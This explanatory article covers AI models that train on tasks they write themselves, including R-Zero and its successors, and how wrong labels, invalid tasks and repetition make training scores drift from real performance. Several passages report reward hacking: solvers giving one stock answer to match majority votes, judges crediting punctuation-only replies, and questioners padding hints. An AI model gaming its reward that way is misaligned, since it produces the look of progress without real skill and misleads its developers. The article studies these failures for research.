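# AI models that train on tasks they write themselves, and how their training scores can part from real performance

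## How a model can train on tasks it wrote itself

A self-generated training loop is a way to improve a language model (a program that generates text, like the ones behind today's chatbots) without new human-written exercises. The model writes tasks, and some procedure gives each task an answer and treats it as correct. Training pushes the model towards those answers, and the cycle repeats with the updated model. Each full pass is called a round. The model before the first round is called the base model, and any claimed gain is measured against it.

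A questioner, which some papers call a challenger or a proposer, writes tasks, and a solver answers them. One model can play both roles, or developers can start with two copies of a base model and train each for one role. R-Zero, a loop for mathematics, uses two copies, and several later loops use it as their baseline. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives enough of the loop's settings to follow a single question from start to finish.

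### One question, one round

Huang and colleagues begin the round by training the questioner for five steps, using a reward that peaks when the solver's answers to a question split about evenly and that shrinks when the question resembles others in the same batch. The questioner is then prompted for new competition-style problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve, and it writes 8,000. One might be "How many six-digit numbers have digits that add up to 52?" The correct answer is 21. Six 9s add up to 54, so the digits must fall short by two. Either one digit is a 7 (six ways) or two digits are 8s (fifteen ways), and the rest are 9s.

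The new question needs a label, which is the answer that training will treat as correct, and there is no answer key to take it from. R-Zero has the solver attempt the question ten times and uses the most common answer as the label, rather than the final answer that the questioner is also instructed to give. If six attempts give 21, three give 15 because they miss the case with a 7, and one gives 6, the label is 21. This is a pseudo-label, because the model supplied it and it has not been checked against an answer key. Other loops use a code interpreter, a test suite or a second model acting as judge instead. Whatever decides that an answer is correct is called the verifier.

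In the third step, R-Zero keeps only questions for which three to seven of the ten answers match the label, so it keeps this one, which has six. Huang and colleagues chose this rule because questions that the solver always or almost never gets right teach it little, and because very low agreement often means that the question is ambiguous or the label unreliable. When they switched the filter off, the solver's average fell from 49.07% to 47.35% on mathematics benchmarks (standard test sets) and from 31.15% to 26.69% on general reasoning.

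The solver then trains on the surviving questions by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training a model produces outputs, each output earns a number (the reward), and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-reward outputs become more probable. Here the reward is 1 if the answer matches the label and 0 if it does not. A bare 1 says little on its own, because a correct answer to a question that the solver always gets right should change nothing, so the procedure needs a baseline to compare with. An older method, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to predict the expected reward. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced a cheaper method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024): sample a group of answers to the same question and use the group's average as the baseline. This is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, and most self-generated training loops use it. Each answer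 gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

R-Zero samples five answers per question at this stage. If three are 21 and two are 15, the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.49. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each 21 an advantage of about +0.82 and each 15 about −1.22. Training then raises the probability of the text that led to 21 and lowers the probability of the text that led to 15. To limit the change, the objective stops rewarding a shift in an answer's probability beyond a set ratio, and most versions add a penalty for moving too far from a fixed reference model. Some versions skip the division. Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, subtracts only the group average, which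 would give +0.4 and −0.6. Either way, if every answer in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, point out that learning therefore stalls if the questioner drifts towards tasks that are all trivial or all impossible. This is the main practical reason for aiming at the middle of the difficulty range.

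After fifteen solver steps the loop repeats. The questioner trains against the updated solver, writes another 8,000 questions, and the solver votes on those.

If six of the ten attempts instead give 15 and only three give the correct answer, 21, the label becomes 15. Agreement is still 60%, so the filter still keeps the question. In training, an attempt that gives 21 earns a reward of 0 and a negative advantage, so the solver gets a little worse at counting digits. The developers see the same numbers as before. The GRPO calculation doesn't depend on whether the label is correct, and when the label is a pseudo-label, no other part of the training loop checks it.

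### Why developers want the loop

Huang and colleagues describe human-written tasks and labels as costly, labour-intensive and hard to scale. They add that a model that learns only from what people can set and mark may have trouble surpassing human ability. In a survey of the field, Yang and colleagues describe the problem as one of pace. Every new task needs an answer or a test, which is expensive to produce in expert domains, and for the hardest tasks, human markers may need a model's help to find the errors.

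A fixed collection of human-written tasks also covers only the topics and difficulty levels its compilers chose. Once a model has learned what it can from the collection, training on it again exposes no new weaknesses. A questioner that adapts to the solver can, at least in principle, keep finding them.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, in two ways with otherwise similar settings: on human-labelled mathematics problems, and in the R-Zero loop. Averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks, the model's score rose from 42.6% to 50.6% with the human-labelled data and to 49.9% with the loop. The loop gave most of the improvement without human labels, which shows why the idea attracts people. However, the result comes from one small model, measured after the third round, when its R-Zero run peaked.

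### From bootstrapping to open-ended writing

Yang and colleagues trace how the idea developed in stages. In 2022, a method called STaR used human-written questions and answers but had the model write its own reasoning, then trained it only on the reasoning that reached the correct answer. Self-Instruct, from the same year, had a model write the tasks too. It generated instructions with matching inputs and outputs, removed near-duplicates and trained on the rest. Neither method had a question-writing model that learned from how well a solver performed.

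In 2024, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* used the model itself as the grader. The model wrote several replies to each prompt and scored them, and training then taught it to prefer the highest-scoring reply to the lowest. A language model also wrote new prompts for this process, but it based them on examples that people had written.

Loops that start with no outside tasks appeared in 2025. Absolute Zero had one model propose and solve small programming puzzles, with a code interpreter as verifier, and R-Zero used voting instead of the interpreter. According to *SPADE* (2026), *Self-Questioning Language Models* started from only a topic prompt. These loops still depend on human input, because the base model has already learned from a vast body of human text, people wrote the questioner's instructions, and people chose mathematics because its answers are easy to compare. Some developers soon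 added outside material again. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes R-Few, which gives the questioner and solver some labelled examples, and SPICE, which draws questions and reference answers from documents.

All of these need answers that can be marked right or wrong, which essays and advice don't have. Huang, Liu and colleagues found a way round this in *G-Zero* (May 2026). Their questioner writes a query together with a hint. The solver replies once without the hint and once with it, and training teaches it to prefer the hinted reply, so that it later gives similar replies without a hint. The questioner's reward is how much the hint shifts the solver's output probabilities. They report a gain of 3.74 points on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests. *J-Zero* (August 2026) instead keeps a judge model and trains it alongside the questioner and solver in every round.

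### Drift

A loop's training score measures how well the solver does on the loop's own tasks, judged against the loop's own labels. A held-out exam, a set of tasks with trusted answers that the loop didn't write, choose or train on, is closer to what a user cares about. Drift is a growing gap between the two scores. A constant gap doesn't count, since the loop's tasks may be easier or harder than the exam. The solver doesn't have to get worse for the loop to drift; it is enough that the training score climbs while the exam score stays flat.

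Ordinary bugs can also cause this pattern. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a catalogue of failures in reinforcement learning, includes a case in which the training code and the exam code format the prompt differently. The reward rises while the exam score falls, and the fix is to use the same formatting code for both. This mismatch is worth ruling out first when a gap appears. Apart from such bugs, drift in a self-generated loop has four main sources: wrong labels, invalid tasks, narrowing variety and reward hacking.

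The digit question labeled 15 is an example of a wrong label. Suppose a solver matches its own labels 90% of the time, only 60% of those labels are right, and it is equally likely to match a right label or a wrong one. Out of 1,000 tasks, 600 have right labels and 400 have wrong ones. The solver matches 540 of the right labels, so it answers those tasks correctly and gets the other 60 wrong. It also matches 360 of the wrong labels, and those answers are wrong. On the remaining 40 tasks it disagrees with a wrong label, and its answers could be all correct, all wrong, or a mix. Its true accuracy is therefore between 54% and 58%, while its training score is 90%.

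Without the independence assumption, the possible range widens to 50–70%, still far below 90%. The figure would be 50% if every disagreement fell on a right label, and 70% if the solver overruled a hundred wrong labels and was correct each time. The truth is probably a little above the 54–58% band, because the solver tends to be consistent on easier questions, where its vote is also more often right.

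A single round like this shows a gap, and a second round shows drift. Suppose that one round earlier the solver matched 80% of its labels and 75% of them were right. By the same reasoning its true accuracy was between 60% and 65%. The training score has since gone up by ten points and the true accuracy has gone down. (These are accuracies on the loop's own tasks, which may have become harder in the meantime. A held-out exam that stays the same from round to round removes that doubt.)

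The 60% figure is plausible. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answer 200 of R-Zero's questions from each of the first three rounds. Taking its answers as the truth, they found that the share of correct pseudo-labels fell from 79% to 63%. A second check in the same work, using Google's Gemini, found a fall from 71% to 49%. GPT-4o and Gemini also make mistakes, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but both checks found a decline. Voting can also make the error permanent. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) cites evidence that training on majority votes can eliminate correct answers that start out in the minority.

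An invalid task has no determinate answer, because it is ambiguous, leaves out a condition or contradicts itself. The solver produces answers to it anyway, and the loop trains on the most common one. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) sampled 200 questions from each of five R-Zero rounds and had a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judge them. The share judged valid fell from 76.5% to 39.5%, so at most 39.5% of the labels in the last pool could have been right, however well the solver voted.

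Training scores can drift from real performance when questions become less varied, even if every label is right. If a questioner settles on digit-sum problems, the solver can become excellent at them and earn a high training score with correct answers, while its score on an exam that includes geometry and probability barely improves. Mishra explains that a few familiar problem types reliably earn the questioner a high reward, and a penalty that compares wording within one batch doesn't push it toward other types. Li and colleagues sorted the round-five sample by underlying structure and found that three question types made up 59.5% of it. R-Zero's repetition check, which looks at shared words, had split the largest type into 22 groups.

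Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting a flaw in how the loop computes it, without doing the intended task. Under majority voting, a solver can always match the majority by giving the same stock answer every time. Yang and colleagues report that prolonged training on majority votes can end in template answers. The same survey also describes judge models that gave credit to replies consisting only of punctuation. The questioner can hack its reward too. In G-Zero, the reward measures how far a hint shifts the solver's output, and a long, padded hint can shift it without helping. Huang and colleagues anticipated this and subtract a penalty once a hint passes about 200 characters.

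## Writing the tasks: difficulty, validity and variety

During training, rewards shape what a questioner writes, just as they shape a solver's answers. In R-Zero, no part of the questioner's reward directly measures whether a question makes sense.

### How R-Zero scores a question

The solver answers each new question ten times, and p is the share of those answers that match the most common one. The main part of the questioner's reward, which Huang and colleagues call the uncertainty reward, is

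uncertainty reward = 1 − 2 × |p − 1/2|

A question scores 1 when five of the ten answers match, 0.8 when four or six match, 0.2 when nine match and 0 when all ten match. The digit-sum question from the previous section scores 0.8 because six of its ten answers were 21.

Huang and colleagues justify the peak at one half with a result about learning from right-or-wrong rewards. If a solver succeeds with probability p, its reward has variance p(1 − p), which sets a minimum for how far the solver is from the best possible one. This minimum is largest at p = 1/2, so questions at that level guarantee the most room for learning. But p in that result is the probability of being correct, whereas R-Zero uses the probability of agreeing with the majority, which differs whenever the majority is wrong.

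With only this reward, a questioner could keep writing one kind of question that the solver answers inconsistently. R-Zero therefore subtracts a repetition penalty based on BLEU, a score for how many short word sequences two texts share. It defines the distance between two questions as 1 − BLEU and clusters questions that lie within 0.5 of each other on average. Each question's penalty is the size of its cluster divided by the size of the batch, and the total reward can't go below zero. For example, a question with an uncertainty reward of 0.8 would keep 0.55 if its cluster held a quarter of the batch. Without the penalty, the solver's average on mathematics benchmarks dropped from 49.07% to 45.76%, about twice the drop from switching off the filter.

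The filter is applied later and keeps questions with three to seven matching answers. Huang and colleagues call it "an implicit quality control mechanism", because the solver's answers to a garbled question should vary so much that few match.

### Why a bad question can earn a high reward

A small change makes the digit question ambiguous: "How many ways are there to write 52 as a sum of six digits?" If order matters, the answer is 21. If it doesn't, the answer is 2, because the only combinations are five 9s with a 7 and four 9s with two 8s. If the solver answers 21 five times, 2 four times and something else once, p is 0.5 and the uncertainty reward is 1, which is higher than the reward for the clear version. The filter keeps the question, the label becomes 21, and training penalises the solver for answering 2, even though that reading is just as sensible.

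The reward uses only the vote counts, which don't show why the answers differ. A 5–4–1 split can come from a hard but fair question on which the solver makes mistakes, or from an ambiguous question on which it makes almost none. Training favours whichever kind of question the questioner can produce more easily, and ambiguous questions are probably easier to write than hard ones.

Questions with no answer can also pass. "What is the smallest six-digit number whose digits are all different and add up to 52?" has no answer because six different digits add up to at most 39. A solver that overlooks the words "all different" will answer 799,999. If four of ten attempts give this answer and the other six all differ, the question scores 0.8 and 799,999 becomes its label. The quality-control argument only works if the solver's errors on a faulty question are all different, but one model answering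 the same question ten times tends to repeat its errors.

The filter's upper limit may raise the share of faulty questions among those that remain. It removes questions on which the solver's answers nearly always agree, and many of those are clear and easy.

### The audit and the repair experiment

In their October 2026 audit, Li and colleagues also checked what the filter let through. The share of valid questions had fallen from 76.5% to 39.5% by round five, and among the round-five questions that passed the filter it was only 27.64%. The last two figures imply that an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one. (Li and colleagues give the filter's range as three to eight matching answers, slightly wider than the range Huang and colleagues report.)

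The filter can raise the share of invalid questions and still help the solver, because it also removes questions that are too easy to teach anything. This is consistent with the earlier finding that the solver scores worse without the filter. Huang and colleagues measured that benefit in a run that peaked at round three, when more of the questions were valid.

Li and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol label a larger collection, drawn from the questions on which R-Zero's solver had trained. Of the 2,240 questions in the final set, 1,317 were invalid. Among the invalid questions, 28.9% contained contradictions, 27.5% had no solution, 23.9% were ambiguous and 13.7% lacked necessary information. Most of the rest were badly formed. The contradictory and unsolvable questions, which make up more than half of the invalid ones, have no answer, so any numerical label for them is wrong.

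Sampling error can't explain a fall of 37 points, since it is only about seven points either way with 200 questions per round. The judge is a bigger concern, because GPT-5.6 Sol is a language model and can misjudge a question. When Li and colleagues used it to label the larger collection, they also instructed it to mark a question as invalid if it couldn't assess the question reliably. If the audit used the same rule, some hard but sound questions would count as invalid, and more would in later rounds if questions get harder. Huang and colleagues found signs that they do. Graded against GPT-4o's answers, the solver from the end of round one scored 59% on round-one questions and 47% on round-three questions, although faulty questions would also lower that score.

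The two papers also share authors, Chengsong Huang and Jiaxin Huang, so the audit is unlikely to rest on a misunderstanding of how R-Zero works. But the audit appears in the paper that introduces R-Quest, the proposed replacement, and poor results for R-Zero make R-Quest look better.

Invalid questions can make a training set less useful to the solver. Li and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same settings, each on a set of 1,273 questions. Both sets contained the same 766 valid questions. One also contained 507 invalid questions, and the other contained versions of those 507 that GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired, keeping the same area of mathematics and changing the difficulty as little as possible. The two models scored about the same at first, but the one trained on the repaired questions finished with an average of 49.91 over seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.54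 for the other.

The base model scores 46.17 in the same paper, so training on the original set barely improved it. This experiment is the best evidence that invalid questions do harm, because it changes the questions and keeps the rest of the training the same. It can't separate the harm of a bad question from the harm of its label, since an invalid question can't have a correct label. About 40% of the original set was invalid, while the audit found that about 72% of round five's filtered questions were, so a late round could do more damage.

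### Repeats with different wording

BLEU compares words, so it misses questions that repeat the same task in a new setting. The question "A lock has six dials numbered 0 to 9. How many settings add up to 52?" shares little wording with the original digit question but has the same solution and answer, 21.

Splitting a common question type across many clusters can nearly remove the penalty for writing it. Three question types made up 59.5% of Li and colleagues' round-five sample, so the largest must have covered at least about a fifth. If that type took up the same share of a questioner's training batch and the procedure put it all in one cluster, each question of that type would lose at least about 0.2 of its reward. If the same questions were spread evenly over the 22 clusters into which the procedure split them, each would lose about 0.01.

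In a related measurement over the first five rounds, the five largest question types grew from 17.0% of R-Zero's training questions to 69.0%.

A separate group with a different Li as lead author (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion eight months earlier in *R-Diverse*. They tracked R-Zero's repetition penalty alongside other measures of repetition. The penalty fell from round to round, which would normally suggest growing variety, but the share of new questions that GPT-4o judged equivalent to an earlier question rose from 71% to 84%. Because the penalty covers only one batch at a time, a questioner can also return to an old type of question in a later round without being penalized.

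Their method, R-Diverse, keeps a memory of past questions and has a small coding model translate each question into a short program that solves it. A word problem about chickens and rabbits and one about cars and wheels become nearly the same program. A second model turns each program into a list of numbers, and R-Diverse compares these numbers instead of the wording. A new question loses reward if it is too close to any single past question or to the memory on average. With R-Diverse, the share of new questions that GPT-4o judged to be repeats fell only from 59% to 53%.

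The R-Diverse paper reports a score of 52.59 on the seven mathematics benchmarks, against 49.07 for R-Zero, a lead of 3.5 points. When Li and colleagues rebuilt R-Diverse from its published description as a baseline for R-Quest, it led R-Zero by only 0.7 points, 49.82 to 49.10. The rebuilt version may lack details that matter, but the smaller lead is a reason for caution about gains that only a method's own developers have measured.

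### R-Quest: rejecting invalid and repeated questions

R-Quest changes the questioner's reward in two ways. The solver can answer INVALID instead of giving a number, and a frozen copy of the base model checks whether a question repeats others in the batch.

A base model has little practice at rejecting questions, so Li and colleagues train it to do so before the loop starts, using 1,943 of the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol labelled. The model scores 1 for correctly answering a valid question or rejecting an invalid one, loses 0.5 for rejecting a valid one, and gets 0 for other mistakes. Because 59% of these questions are invalid, a model that always answered INVALID would average 0.59 without the deduction, which lowers that average to about 0.38.

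In the loop, the solver first answers each new question nine times, under instructions that allow the answer INVALID. If more than half of the answers are INVALID, the questioner's reward is one half minus the share of INVALID answers, or about −0.28 for seven out of nine. Otherwise, the solver attempts the question ten more times under ordinary instructions, and the uncertainty reward has the same shape as R-Zero's at half the scale. The ambiguous question about sums of six digits, which earned the maximum in R-Zero, would now earn the questioner a negative reward if the solver notices the ambiguity.

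The novelty check asks whether two questions have the same mathematical setup and ask for the same kind of result. A batch has about 2,000 questions and so about two million pairs, too many to compare. R-Quest instead compares each question with K others chosen at random and gives no reward if any of them matches. Here p stands for the share of the other questions in the batch that are of the same type, not for the solver's agreement. Each comparison misses the type with probability 1 − p, so the question passes with probability of about

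(1 − p)^K

With K = 8, this is 0.9^8, or about 43%, for a type that makes up 10% of the batch, and 0.7^8, or about 6%, for one that makes up 30%. The questioner can still get a reward fairly often for a moderately common type, but gets almost none for a type that takes over the batch. Doubling K to 16 reduced repetition further, but the solver did worse on mathematics in every round than with K = 8. Li and colleagues suggest that the stricter check also blocked harder versions of familiar problems, which the solver could still have learned from.

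On Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Quest's best score in five rounds was 51.64. It was 51.02 without the novelty check and 50.27 without the validity check. R-Zero, which has neither check, reached 49.10. A version that never updated the solver's initial skill at rejecting questions reached only 49.93. R-Quest's lead over R-Zero is modest over five rounds but much larger over ten.

GPT-5.6 Sol judged 88.0% of R-Quest's first-round questions valid, and between 94.5% and 97.5% from round four onwards. Unlike the benchmark scores, these figures are partly circular, because the solver learned what counts as invalid from the same judge's labels.

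The solver also makes many mistakes when judging whether questions are valid. On 297 questions that Li and colleagues kept out of training, the round-ten solver rejected 86.36% of the invalid ones, while R-Zero's solver never rejected more than about 26%. But its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on valid and invalid questions, was only 72.93%, which means it wrongly rejected about 40% of the valid questions. Those figures come from one response per question, and the training loop uses a majority of nine, so the share of valid questions rejected in training may be different. When the check rejects a valid question, the solver doesn't train on it and the questioner loses reward for writing it.

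R-Quest also depends on a stronger outside model to get started. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the questions and worked out the reference answers, and people reviewed the cases that remained unclear. The loop makes no calls to that model afterwards, but 10% of the solver's training data in every round still comes from this labelled set. In a subject where no stronger model can label the questions, people would need to do it.

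### Other ways to choose tasks

A reward based on one solver's uncertainty misses questions that the solver gets confidently wrong, because all ten answers match and the reward is zero. Selvendran and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, add a reward for disagreement among three solvers. Two are the same trained Qwen model at different levels of randomness, and the third is a small Llama model. Each solver's most common answer counts as its vote. The disagreement reward is the entropy of the three votes, a measure of how evenly they are spread, scaled so that it is 0 when all three agree, about 0.58 when one differs and 1 when all differ. If both Qwen solvers always answer 21 and Llama always answers 15, none of them is uncertain, but the disagreement reward is about 0.58.

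They report an average gain of 1.34 points over R-Zero on three sets of competition mathematics and a loss of 0.60 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The comparison is weak because the R-Zero baseline had one round of training, while their method started from an R-Zero solver and added another round of questioner and solver training. Part of the gain may come from that extra round. The method also roughly triples the computation, and they haven't tested it over several rounds. It doesn't address validity either, since an ambiguous question like the sum-of-digits one can earn the disagreement reward if Qwen and Llama answer different interpretations of it.

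Another approach does not train the questioner. In *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (Deng, Wang and Wang, 2026), a frozen language model writes 2,000 tasks and then rewrites each one. The solver attempts both versions. The new version replaces the old one if the solver's answers to it are more divided, and only some of the time if they are less divided. After three rounds the solver did about as well as R-Zero's, in 52% to 61% less time, but for two of the three models the R-Zero runs used larger pools of questions, which accounts for some of the time saved.

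This result seems to conflict with evidence that the questioner needs training. Huang and colleagues' solver averaged 45.01 on mathematics with questions from an untrained questioner and 49.93 with questions from a trained one. The two findings are consistent if the gains come from adapting the tasks to the solver, either by training the questioner or by selecting from the tasks a fixed model writes.

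Deng and colleagues also prove that, for an idealised version of their method, a single answer from the solver becomes about as accurate as the initial model's majority vote. The proof doesn't show that the solver learns answers the initial model couldn't produce. If the initial model's majority answer to the digit question is 15, the proof implies only that the solver will give 15 more consistently.

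*Learning What to Practice* presents DiagEvo, which writes questions that target a solver's particular weaknesses. A separate, frozen language model compares a solver attempt that missed the label with one that matched it, finds the earliest step where they differ and describes the cause in general terms. In one case, both attempts at a logarithm equation found the same two candidate solutions, but only one checked that the logarithms were defined for them. The frozen model recorded a failure to check such restrictions, and the questioner then wrote questions that required the check. DiagEvo stops targeting a weakness when the solver's answers to questions about it agree at least 70% of the time on average.

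Over three runs on Qwen3-8B-Base, DiagEvo averaged 72.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, against 67.8% for R-Zero. Without the record of weaknesses, DiagEvo reached 69.5%, and the average question grew from 45.6 words to 168.9, partly because the questioner added story text that didn't affect the mathematics. DiagEvo does use some outside data, because its developers tested on 600 labelled questions to choose its settings and which version of the solver to keep.

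A wrong label can lead to a wrong diagnosis. If the digit question is labeled 15 when the correct answer is 21, the attempt that gave 21 counts as the failure, and the model looks for a weakness in correct reasoning.

DiagEvo uses the same questioner reward as R-Zero, so it still rewards ambiguous questions, but its filter is stricter. Besides moderate agreement, the filter requires the most common answer to have at least 1.6 times as many votes as the next. The sum-of-digits question, with five votes for 21 and four for 2, has a ratio of 1.25 and is rejected. Adding this rule raised the mathematics average by 1.4 points. The rule catches near ties between two answers, but it can't detect an error that most of the solver's attempts share. Six votes for 15 and three for 21 give a ratio of 2, so the question passes with the wrong label, 15.

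## Labelling answers when no answer key exists

A clear question still needs a label before the solver can train on it. R-Zero uses the solver's most common answer, so the quality of its training data depends on how often that answer is right.

### When voting helps

Suppose the solver attempts the digit-sum question nine times. Each attempt has a 60% chance of reaching the correct answer, 21, the attempts are independent, and every failed attempt gives the same rival answer, 15. The label is correct if at least five attempts give 21. Writing C(9, k) for the number of ways to choose which k attempts succeed,

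P(correct label) = sum over k = 5 to 9 of C(9, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(9−k) ≈ 0.73

Voting therefore raises accuracy from 60% to about 73%, and 101 attempts would raise it to about 98%. If each attempt has a 40% chance of reaching 21, voting lowers accuracy to about 27%, and 101 attempts would lower it to about 2%. Adding votes increases the chance that the solver's most probable answer wins, whether or not it is correct.

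The correct answer can win with fewer than half the votes if the mistakes differ from one another. Suppose each attempt still has a 40% chance of giving 21, but the wrong attempts are spread evenly over six answers instead of all giving the same one. Then 21 is the most common of nine answers about 67% of the time, counting ties as failures. So voting works best on questions with many possible mistakes, none of them especially likely.

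These calculations also assume that the solver has the same chance of success on every question. In practice it misreads some questions, and nine attempts by one model tend to repeat the same misreading. Suppose the solver is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, again with one rival answer. Its average is still 60%. Voting gives the correct label almost always on the first half but only about 10% of the time on the second, so its overall accuracy is about 55%, lower than the 60% from a single attempt.

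Training then uses the winning answer as the label. If that answer is 15, training penalises the attempts that give 21, which can make later votes less accurate too. For example, if the solver's chance of reaching 21 on similar questions falls from 40% to 35%, the chance that the next vote among nine attempts picks 21 drops from 27% to 17%.

### How accurate R-Zero's labels were

Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to audit labels chosen by voting. In round one, the base model's own answers to that round's questions matched GPT-4o's 48% of the time, while the labels chosen by its votes matched 79% of the time. In round three, after two rounds of training, the solver's own answers to the new questions matched 45% of the time and the voted labels 63%. Voting's advantage over a single answer had shrunk from 31 points to 18.

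Huang and colleagues continued the Gemini audit for a fourth round and tested a variant in which one model acts as both questioner and solver. The table gives the share of labels that the checks counted as correct.

| Round | Two models, checked by GPT-4o | Two models, checked by Gemini | One model in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71.0% | 63.4% |
| 2 | 69% | 56.2% | 46.6% |
| 3 | 63% | 48.8% | 32.6% |
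| 4 | – | 42.2% | 33.8% |

The one-model variant started with worse labels and lost accuracy faster. Its average on the mathematics benchmarks peaked at 47.31 after one round and fell to 43.89 after four, while the two-model version peaked at 49.12 after three. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model that writes its own questions becomes overconfident in its answers. That seems plausible, since a misunderstanding that produces a faulty question would also produce a confident answer to it, but the experiment doesn't test this.

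Smaller solvers showed almost the same decline as the 4-billion-parameter model in the table. Over four rounds, Gemini's figure fell from 70.6% to 44.0% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and from 69.4% to 45.2% for one with 1.7 billion. The questioner's reward probably cancels the advantage in labelling accuracy that a larger model would be expected to have, because the reward favours questions that split the solver's answers, so a stronger solver gets harder questions.

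Because the auditors are language models, these percentages measure agreement with another model, whose mistakes could bias the result in either direction. When GPT-4o gets a hard question wrong and the vote gets it right, the audit counts a correct label as an error. If GPT-4o made more mistakes as the questions became harder, label accuracy would appear to fall even if it stayed constant. But for this to explain the whole decline with true label accuracy steady at 80%, GPT-4o's accuracy would have to drop from about 99% to 79% in three rounds.

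The audit can also overstate the labels' accuracy when the auditor and the solver make the same mistake. GPT-4o answered every question, including any that had no correct answer. If it also overlooked the words "all different" in the impossible six-digit question and answered 799,999, the audit would count that label as correct. Li and colleagues found that the share of valid questions fell from round to round, which suggests that later audits included more unanswerable questions. That would make the later labels look better than they were. The two audits also used different samples, so disagreement between GPT-4o and Gemini may not fully explain the gap between their figures.

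### What happens when a model trains on its own votes for longer

R-Zero produces bad questions and bad labels together, so it is hard to tell how much damage the voting does. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, on existing problems instead of ones written by a model, and hid the answers. At each training step, the model answered 16 problems 32 times each. The most common answer to a problem became its label, and each of the 32 answers earned 1 if it matched the label and 0 if it didn't. For comparison, they trained the same model on the true answers.

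The experiments used three collections of training problems and tested on competition questions from outside them. On two of the collections, training on votes worked about as well as training on the true answers. On the third, DAPO, which has about 17,400 harder problems, the vote-trained model reached about 75% of the final performance of the model trained on true answers. At its peak, the vote-trained model scored roughly twice as high as the base model, whichever collection it trained on. These early gains are real because the test questions came from elsewhere and had trusted answers.

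On DAPO, the gains ended after roughly 400 to 600 steps. Test accuracy then fell sharply while the reward jumped, and the model's output probabilities moved far from those of the base model. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found near-random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Training for more than two passes through one of the easier collections also ended in collapse, a lasting fall in real performance after early gains.

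Majority voting allows a form of reward hacking in which the model gives a stock answer. It has little chance of recovering, because once all 32 attempts match, the advantages are all zero. Only a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model then pushes it back.

Shafayat and colleagues tried taking the labels from a frozen copy of the base model instead, which voted once on every problem. Training stayed stable and reached a similar level of performance. Since the solver can't alter these fixed labels, it no longer gains reward by giving the same answer to everything, but the base model's mistakes stay in the labels permanently. R-Zero falls between the two versions, because its labels stay fixed for the fifteen solver steps of a round and the updated solver then votes on new questions.

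Training on easier problems also delayed the collapse. When Shafayat and colleagues kept only the third of DAPO on which the votes agreed most, the model kept improving over three passes through the data and nearly matched a model trained on true answers to the full collection. The questions a model can learn most from are also those on which the vote is least reliable, which is a problem for R-Zero because its filter discards questions with very high agreement.

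### A case in which the labels improved

Label accuracy doesn't always fall. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EasyRL, a method that draws its training problems from a fixed collection. The collection has 2,000 fairly easy problems with human labels and 18,000 harder ones with the labels hidden. The model trains on the labelled problems first. It then attempts each unlabelled problem twice and accepts the answer if both attempts agree. If they differ, the model is shown both answers and either picks one or solves the problem again. The most uncertain problems are left for the next round, and the human-labelled problems stay in the training mix throughout.

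Over three rounds, the accuracy of the labels on the unlabelled collection rose from 31.9% to 37.1% and then 38.3% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 41.1% to 46.0% and then 46.5% for a 7-billion-parameter model. The larger model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.5 to 50.6, compared with 43.3 after ordinary training on the 2,000 labelled problems alone and 49.5 after training on all 20,000 with their true labels. The difference between 50.6 and 49.5 is too small to mean much, because one of the five benchmarks has only 30 questions and counts as much as the others.

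These figures can rise while R-Zero's fall mainly because EasyRL tests its improving solver on the same problems each time, whereas R-Zero uses a new set that its questioner has made harder and more often invalid. A solver could get better at mathematics in both loops and still produce less accurate labels in R-Zero. EasyRL's initial training on human labels also helps. When Yu and colleagues removed it, the final average fell by 2.0 points for the smaller model and 3.5 for the larger one.

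More than half the labels were still wrong in every round, however. They were worst on the problems the model had put off, where accuracy fell from 24.7% in round two to 13.8% in round three for the smaller model and from 29.5% to 14.1% for the larger. The average over all problems hides this. The smaller model's first-round label accuracy was lower with four attempts per problem (28.2%) than with two (31.9%), although the extra step for disagreements makes this an imperfect test of voting. When Yu and colleagues continued the smaller model's run to five rounds, its benchmark average levelled off at 40.4 in round four and fell to 39.5 in round five.

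### Building a label from easier pieces

A model that can't solve a long problem may still be able to solve its parts. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this to make labels that are more accurate than the model's direct answers. The method splits a problem into parts, has the model solve each part and joins the results with a fixed rule. The model then trains to answer the whole problem directly, with the joined answer as the label, and the next round uses longer problems.

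One of Shin and colleagues' tests uses Bash, a language for typing commands to a computer. Commands can form a pipeline, in which each one works on the output of the one before. The model writes `head -5` when asked to output the first five lines of a file, and `sort -r` when asked to sort a file in descending order. The rule joins them into `head -5 | sort -r`, which becomes the label for the two-step instruction. Shin and colleagues first trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on reference answers for 119 single commands. They then ran three rounds on pipelines of two, three and four commands.

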